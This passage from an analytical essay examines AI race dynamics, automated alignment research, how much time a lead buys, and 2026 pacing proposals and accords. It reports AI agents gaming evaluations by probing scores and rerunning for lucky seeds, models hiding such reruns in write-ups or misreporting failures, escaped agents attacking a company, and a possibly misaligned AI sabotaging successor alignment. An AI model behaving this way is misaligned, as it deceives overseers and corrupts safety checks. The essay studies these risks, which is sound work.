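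Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than good forecasters do. Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, and some risks were rated by as few as 34 people. When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

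The experts were judging future harm, so their answers can't show whether companies have already cut safety work. Some mentioned race pressure and the advantage of moving first when explaining their ratings of the most severe risks. This shows that specialists find the mechanism plausible, but most probably drew on the same news reports and arguments as everyone else.

### Was competition the cause?

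The written policies of OpenAI and Anthropic are the most direct evidence, because each company made its own precautions depend on what rivals do. Employees have also described pressure from competition, and more than 1,200 people at AI companies signed a letter in 2026 that referred to "intense competitive pressure". But a company that reduces safety work for profit may prefer to blame its rivals, since this makes its decision look forced. Accounts from former employees can also mislead, because people who leave in protest are more likely to speak publicly than colleagues who think the company is careful enough.

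Showing that competition caused a change requires knowing what the same company would have done without rivals. It would still have had investors, impatient managers and doubts about the danger, any of which could lead it to shorten a test or refuse a request for computers. Rivals also affect some of these causes. For example, investors may demand quick growth because they fear that another company will take the market, so the effects of competition and money on a decision cannot be fully separated.

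The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ and xAI an F, and found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The two companies compete for many of the same customers and researchers, so competition evidently leaves companies some choice about how careful to be. It might still make all of them less careful, but comparing them with each other can't show that.

Better records would allow a stronger test. If the race models are right, a company should spend less on safety and test for less time when a rival catches up, and do the opposite when its lead grows. Researchers could look for this pattern if several companies regularly disclosed how much computing they use for safety and how long they test, using the same definitions. They could learn even more if a common rule slowed every developer at once. If companies then gave safety a larger share, that would support the view that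 competition had been holding it down. Companies that kept the share at 6% would need another explanation for it.

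## Could AI systems do the safety research in time?

If AI speeds up research in general, it should speed up safety research too. Thousands of AI researchers working day and night might fit many years of safety research into an 18-month takeoff. OpenAI founded its Superalignment team on this idea. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

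Safety research by AI systems could change Gan's results a lot, because safety knowledge in that model grows at the same rate however capable AI becomes. If it grew four times as fast, the hazard at the end of an 18-month race would be about 0.2% of what it would be without that knowledge, instead of 21%. The total risk would fall less sharply, since some of the danger comes before the knowledge has built up.

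For the plan to work, AI has to speed up safety research about as much as capability research. People have to be able to check the results or, where they can't, to trust the AI that produced them. Developers also have to give the AI systems doing safety research enough computing power.

### If safety research speeds up less

Suppose AI makes capability research ten times faster and safety research four times faster. One year then brings ten years' worth of capability progress at the old pace and four years' worth of safety progress. That is far more safety research than people could have done alone, but each year's worth of capability progress now comes with less than five months' worth of safety research instead of a full year's.

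If AI did five-sixths of safety research ten times faster and people did the remaining sixth at their old speed, the research as a whole would speed up only fourfold, by Amdahl's law. That sixth might be deciding what to test and whether the results are convincing.

The developer could slow capability research to four times its old pace, so that safety research keeps up. It could also move computing power from capability research to safety research. Suppose capability research has 90% of the research computers and safety research has 10%, and quadrupling the computing power for either doubles its pace. If the developer raises safety's share to 40%, both kinds of research run at about eight times their old pace.

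| Choice | Capability speed | Safety speed | Time for ten years' worth of capability progress | Safety progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10× | 4× | 12 months | 4 years' worth |
| Slow capability research | 4× | 4× | 30 months | 10 years' worth |
| Move computing power | 8.2× | 8× | 15 months | 9.8 years' worth |

Nobody knows how much safety research the control problem requires. If it needs three years' worth, even the developer at full speed will finish with time to spare. If it needs eight, only the other two choices are enough. The example makes moving computing power to safety research look more valuable than it is, because some of that research depends on people or on waiting and would not speed up.

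A race discourages both choices. By the time a rival at full speed has made ten years' worth of capability progress, the developer that moved computing power has made about eight, and the one that slowed down has made four. For the developer that moved computing power, a delay of less than three months amounts to almost two years' progress at the old pace. The AI systems doing safety research could also use the same chips for capability research, so assigning them to safety means giving up more capability progress as they improve.

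### Why capability gains are easier to score

AI agents improve a result fastest when they can try something, get a score and try again. Capability research offers plenty of scores, such as how fast a program runs or how many problems a model solves. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that developers can ultimately measure capability objectively, for example by revenue, but have to assess alignment using human judgement, which may be faulty. The reader adds that capability researchers can recover from a failure and try again, which may not be true of alignment.

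Safety results are also harder to interpret. If a test for hidden goals finds nothing, the model may have none, or the test may have missed them. A score can improve because the model has learned what the test looks for, much as Google's model stopped mentioning its shortcuts. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that unreliable feedback can steer improvement away from its intended direction. Unreliable feedback therefore affects capability research too, but there the developer is more likely to notice that the product doesn't work.

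Some safety research is much easier to automate. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* observes that many tasks in this research are typical software engineering, such as writing and debugging code or finding good training data. AI should speed these up about as much as it speeds up the same tasks in capability research.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has tested the idea on problems with a clear score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). The weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model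 to 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked separately but shared their findings, and they did better when each started from a different research direction.

The agents' methods were less impressive elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. The researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't apply the method well enough, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data.

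The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. Others trained the same model repeatedly with different random starting points and kept the version that happened to score highest. When the researchers blocked some of these tricks, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

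In the second, broader trial, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, 2026) set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test secret from them. The best method for each fault closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. It also beat the untrained model on the secret test.

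For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. Even so, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a developer could afford to have agents try many ideas.

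Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of it was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. But Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision about what counted as cheating, and the agents were running the same model, so it could have missed cheating that the agents also didn't recognise as cheating.

In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the test covered only the same ten faults. The title of the web version of the research, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, is more cautious and describes the result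 better.

These methods took about half an hour to train, so the agents could try hundreds of them. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder faults will appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers will need many runs of that length to study them. They therefore think alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

### How well AI does open-ended research

Models are much weaker when nobody has defined the problem or the scoring in advance. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness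 if a developer wants AI to judge safety research as well as do it.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the test, in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and Astra reported this as a finding about the models' abilities. The same mistake in a test for dangerous capabilities could make a dangerous model look harmless.

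Epoch AI also asked two models to invent a new training method, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. The benchmark was a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the better model achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain once they allowed for its slower training. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get lucky scores, and disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups. People would therefore have to check all of the work carefully, which takes up much of the time automation was supposed to save.

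These weaknesses hold back capability research too. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) argues that improving scores on checkable tasks will not be enough to produce explosive progress. If so, a short takeoff may not happen until AI can also do the harder kinds of safety research. The danger is greater if AI can advance capability research a long way through scored tasks while safety research still depends on work that nobody can score. AI is improving quickly at both. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents already complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

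AI may be more useful for checking research than for having ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. Such checking would help with safety claims that an experiment can test, but not with arguments about how a superintelligence would behave.

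Developers' own precautions can also hinder safety research by AI systems. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that the filters meant to stop models from giving dangerous help sometimes block them from doing alignment tasks.

### Can people trust AI to align AI?

Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance of working but could fail in many ways. His 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* calls automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety. The next essay in the series, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, recommends starting with research that people can check through experiments or mathematical proof. AI could do a huge amount of this work, and the results would help people safely automate the rest, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research. This might include deciding what would count as good evidence that a superintelligence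 is safe.

The plan can seem as circular as Good's hope that an ultraintelligent machine would explain how to control it, because people need a trustworthy AI to help them make AI trustworthy. An AI with bad goals could do excellent research on most questions but leave one flaw in the method for aligning its successor.

Developers could start by aligning a system about as capable as a good human researcher, instead of a superintelligence. Such a system is easier to test and monitor, and less able to carry out a complicated deception. It could help align a slightly more capable system, as Sonnet 5 did for the early version of Opus 4.8, and that system could help align the next. But errors can build up along the chain. If each step has a 95% chance of success and nobody can correct a failure, the chance that ten steps all succeed is about 60%.

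People also need to trust AI systems less when they can check the work. They can check a proof whatever the motives of the AI that wrote it, though somebody still has to decide whether it proves the right thing. Researchers could similarly test an AI-invented method for finding hidden goals by training such a goal into a small model and seeing whether the method finds it. Even if it did, they would be less sure that the method works on a superintelligence, whose goals might be harder to find than any that people know how to plant.

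Honest AI systems could also produce misleading safety research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe a plan to give AI agents more and more of the research until they have the main responsibility for it. They argue that this could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work, because people are poor judges of many alignment tasks.

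Adding more AI reviewers might not solve this. If ten independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. But ten copies of one model could all miss it for the same reason, which would leave the chance at 30%. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that people may become complacent if the early stages go well. The trials so far are on tasks where success is easiest to measure, so they are weak evidence about tasks where success is harder to measure.

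### Does safety research need frontier models?

Chen and colleagues note that some faults first appear in the most capable models, or are too minor in weaker ones for anyone to have written a test for them. Wen and colleagues found that some approaches failed on small models but might work on larger ones. More capable models should also be better at safety research. A developer could therefore argue that a long delay now would achieve little, and that it should build the next model to study it.

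This is a good reason to doubt that researchers could solve the whole problem with today's models, but a weaker reason for developing at full speed, because researchers need time with a new model as well as access to it. If a developer replaces its best model every three months, a six-month study will describe a model already two generations old. The argument also does not require every developer to build its own frontier model, since one developer could let outside researchers study its model.

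Once AI has made safety research four times faster, six extra months allow as much research as two years did before. A developer that expects AI to do most of its safety research therefore has more reason to slow down after that speedup than before it, provided that it gives the AI enough computing power to do the research.

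## Is it safer if a careful developer races ahead?

A developer can take extra months for safety research only if it has a large enough lead. Some people therefore think that a careful developer should race. They argue that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and that a careful developer is less likely to lose control of it and can use its lead to work on safety before rivals catch up.

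### The argument for companies and for countries

Dario Amodei defends Anthropic on similar grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He described Anthropic's course as a middle way, in which the company builds carefully, succeeds commercially and gets others to compete on safety.

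*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, explains how this "Race to the Top" is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and good practices attract staff. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies soon become much more interested in it. Amodei denies that the idea means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. But he thinks it works best for the company in front, so Anthropic has a reason to want to lead.

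Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, applied similar reasoning to countries. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarises its argument as saying that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the national argument more bluntly in June 2024. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely with China, partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". According to Rendall and colleagues, he thought the country could "cash in" part of the lead by doing extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

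Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets a target of a 12-to-24-month American lead. It warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

### How much time does a lead buy?

A developer that is six months ahead can pause for six months before its nearest rival draws level. If it goes at half speed instead, the rival needs twelve months to catch up. The leader makes six months' worth of progress in that time, so it again gains six extra months. It can use its lead only once, so however it slows down, the extra time it gains adds up to no more than the lead itself.

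Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. Gan's model assumes a large benefit from a 12-month pause. By either standard, a leader would need to be at least a year ahead to take that time without being overtaken.

The United States does not seem to be very far ahead of China. Anthropic estimated that the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by "at least several months", but called such estimates uncertain. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also estimates a gap of several months or more.

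The American lead in chips is much larger. Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of the Chinese company Huawei, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter export controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Anthropic blames the much smaller gap between models on loopholes in the controls and on distillation, which means training a model on a better one's answers. If that is right, a country with far more chips can still have only a short lead, because rivals learn from the models it releases. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

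The gap between the leading American companies is harder to estimate in months, since each has unreleased models. In September, Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning. Sam Altman has described the rivalry as a "race dynamic in the fog of war", which suggests that the companies are unsure who is ahead.

A company that wants to stay ahead can delay for safety work only as long as its lead over its nearest rival, wherever that rival is. If American AI is 18 months ahead of China's but the leading American company is two months ahead of the next, that company can delay for two months. The country could use the other 16 months for safety only if something slowed all its developers together. So even a large national lead is of little use for safety without coordination at home.

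### Would the leader spend it on safety?

In the 2013 race model, a leader that knows how far ahead it is takes as many precautions as it can without letting its rival overtake it. This gives the argument some support, but the model's leader has no customers or investors to lose.

Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But in February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

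Anthropic also has more to lose now that it is a public company. It went public on 19 November 2026, and each of its seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts say that commercial demands could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints four of the seven directors, exists partly to resist this pressure. But all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust.

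A leader also has to choose when to pause. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. If the leader waits until an intelligence explosion is under way, researchers will be able to learn more, but the leader may have only weeks to recognise the danger and stop. Stopping then would also use up the most valuable months of its lead.

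A government might not use a lead to work on safety either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would consider a safety regime an important goal. They write that the Trump administration has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment.

### Does a careful developer make the others go faster?

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and calls this a real tension in Anthropic's strategy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which developers loosen their commitments so that they don't fall behind, development speeds up, and they have more reason to loosen them again.

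An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a careful company stays out of the race. If it joins, it has a 50% chance of winning, and its system would have only a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| What the careful company's entry does to the race | Risk if it wins | Risk if another wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 15% | 30% | 22.5% |
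| Everyone has less time for safety | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Others copy its safety methods | 15% | 20% | 17.5% |

In the second row, the careful company is still twice as safe as its rivals, but its entry has not reduced the risk of catastrophe. The example also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If both systems are built and either could escape control independently, the risk in the first row rises to about 40%, higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

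Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger for Anthropic. Amodei's stories about recruits are evidence that rivals copy some of its practices, but they don't show how much Anthropic's existence has sped those rivals up.

### Who is the careful developer?

Some developers seem to be more careful than others. In the Future of Life Institute's ratings, Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, while xAI scored 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. But Anthropic's grade was only a C+, and being more careful than competitors is a much lower standard than being careful enough to control a superintelligence.

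The ratings give less support to the national argument. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* notes that the three companies that failed are American, Chinese and European. An American victory would not put a careful developer ahead if the winner were xAI.

Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese developers as a group take fewer precautions. It reports that only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But that test measures how easily people can misuse a model, and a model that refuses every malicious request could still have bad goals of its own.

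Developers also judge the safety of their own systems, and several may race at once because each thinks its own is the safest, as in Tan's "saviour premium". Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company is currently winning, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A leader has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down together, since that would preserve its lead. This doesn't make its advice wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to check it.

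### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, disputed the company's claim to be the careful developer. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers also said Anthropic had presented self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

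According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. Another was Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People can all distrust Anthropic without agreeing on how fast to build AI.

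Max Tegmark also signed, although the Future of Life Institute, which he chairs, ranks Anthropic first. These positions are consistent, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe. But the signatories did not address whether people would be better off if Anthropic stopped and its rivals carried on, which is what a defender of the company would ask.

Amodei responded to doubts about the company's commitment the next day, though he was discussing the stock market listing and not directly the statement. He promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. Under this promise, Anthropic decides how long is necessary. In his November essay, however, Amodei proposed legislation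 with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and reported that outside evaluators had begun working inside the company.

### Would an American lead make the world safer?

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman (2024), argues that the usual reasons for an American race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. Supporters of the race tend to assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If both are true, China would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeded, so the race could lead to war. The race would also undermine liberal democracy and raise the risk of losing control of the AI. They conclude that the two countries are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and that cooperation is achievable.

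Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, but think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to slow down for safety at that point, which would give its rival a reason to attack and more time to do it. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, although one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for racing was to prevent lasting totalitarian rule.

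In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the winner of a race might not get a decisive advantage, and that racing would make safety research less effective. They also point out that the main benefit of racing is to stop an adversary from dominating, which cooperation or carefully designed deterrence might achieve with less danger. Their case therefore depends on whether those alternatives would work.

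One critic, Bauschard (2026), agrees with Amodei in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't stop by itself while China continues, but asks which capabilities the United States needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asks why anyone should expect the United States to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

### Is China racing?

According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and in public China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance almost entirely to "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which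 may gain from exaggerating the threat. China's national programmes also seem to have other priorities. Brookings describes them as aimed at applying AI in areas such as manufacturing, health care and education.

Anthropic disagrees about China's ambitions. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and is already buying AI for its armed forces. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

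This evidence shows that China wants to be strong in AI, but a country can want that without trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. By late 2026 Anthropic alone was spending more than twice as much per year on computing.

China may also be holding back because it lacks chips. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese developers call the shortage a main constraint, so they might go faster if they could buy more. China's current pace is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with as many chips as the United States. But Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to join a race if it comes to believe one is under way, so an American race could make matters worse.

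### What would delay cost?

A careful developer might also race because waiting would delay AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this argument, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky maintain that everyone will die if anyone builds such an AI. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone will die if nobody does. Clark (2026) quotes this reply in *Import AI 445*.

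In his models, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now and assumes that superintelligence could greatly lengthen their lives. Suppose someone can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,000 years with it if all goes well. On that basis alone, building it is worthwhile for them even if the chance of catastrophe is 95%, because a 5% chance of 1,000 years gives an expected 50 years, more than the 40 without it.

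They may still have reason to want a delay. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence would either kill everyone or end death from disease and old age, those who die during a year's delay miss their chance of the good outcome. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the delay still benefits people on average if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. At a 75% risk, a cut of 0.2 points is enough, because the good outcome they would miss is less likely. Gan starts by assuming that a 12-month pause cuts the risk by 35 points.

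The balance is different for someone who is seriously ill. A person with a 20% chance of dying within the year is better off not waiting if the risk of dying from superintelligence is 10%, even if a year's delay would remove that risk. This helps explain why Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier date. His models also discount later benefits and allow for a better quality of life after superintelligence, both of which can weaken the case for waiting. But they include safety progress too, and in Clark's summary, slowing down at the very end might make sense but would be risky.

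The results depend heavily on leaving out future generations. Bostrom emphasised in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had set aside the aim of minimising existential risk and that other important factors would affect which date is best overall. If people who might live later also count, a small reduction in the chance of extinction can justify a much longer delay. Even some people who think about their own survival reject the case for speed. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, feared that the race could kill him before he reached 65.

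A pause could also create danger later if developers kept buying chips while it lasted. If their computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, they would have 16 times as much after two years. They could then train a far more capable model in one step, without the intermediate models that would have shown researchers what was going wrong.

This is a stronger objection to a complete halt than to slower development, which would still produce intermediate models. Developers might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, or use the spare ones for safety research. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. Under his version of pacing, companies could keep training models but would take more time to make each one safe.

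## What could give developers more time?

A developer that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead over its rivals. To gain more, it needs them to slow down too. Developers also need a way to check that the others are slowing down, because a company that can hide its progress for long enough gains by cheating. Safety research has to continue while capability research slows, since a delay in which nobody learns how to make AI safer only postpones the danger.

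### The calls for pacing in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that AI was doing more and more of the work of building AI, and that the world had no tools for deliberately slowing this down, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Amodei, the company's chief executive, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government regulate the most capable models roughly as it regulates aircraft. Approved outsiders would test each model for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and the government could block a model that posed too great a risk. This would stop some releases but would not limit how fast a developer built its next model. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, also from June, called for democratic governments, rather than any one company, to decide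 the pace of AI.

On 28 July, employees of competing companies released a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

By the next day 1,224 people had signed, including Amodei, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a roundup of reactions by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a count that put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff, and notes that xAI was conspicuously missing.

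Mowshowitz thinks so many people supported the statement because they could sign it without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether it is time to act. Nate Soares thought this made it too soft. The signatories mentioned security measures and stronger oversight as uses for the extra time, but Soares doubts that either would hold back an AI that can improve itself.

By September, Amodei wanted an actual slowdown and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take control of computers across the whole internet.

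Under Amodei's plan, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it was keeping its promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

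### The White House accord

The agreement the companies signed that month was much less demanding. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any faults. An outside auditor or evaluator should repeat this check. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company acts on them.

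The accord contains no penalties, no limit on speed and no new legal requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

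In Gan's model, developers hurry because they fall behind if they wait and because others bear part of the danger they create. Audits change neither, so Gan expects developers to race as fast under the accord as they did before. If the audits made AI safer at any given speed, developers might even speed up a little, as they do in the model when a rule makes them spend more on safety.

Gan's result may be too pessimistic about individual cases, because an auditor who found a serious fault could persuade a board to delay a release. The accord could also help prepare for a limit on speed, since verifying one would require outside auditors. But the accord's auditors report to the company's own board and rivals learn nothing from them, so it doesn't give a developer the assurance it would need to slow down.

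### What should a speed limit measure?

A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to state, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same chips. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limiting capability itself. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before it crossed each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

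Such a limit needs a number, and earlier in November Pachocki had suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict an enormous amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. Perplexity is measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

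Suppose a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. The lowest possible value is 1, but no model can reach it on ordinary text, because people don't write predictably. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss and which is also better when lower.

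Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had improved by an agreed amount. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that pretraining loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many tests have become obsolete. This measure also reflects gains in efficiency, which a limit on chips would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers it to computing power for this reason.

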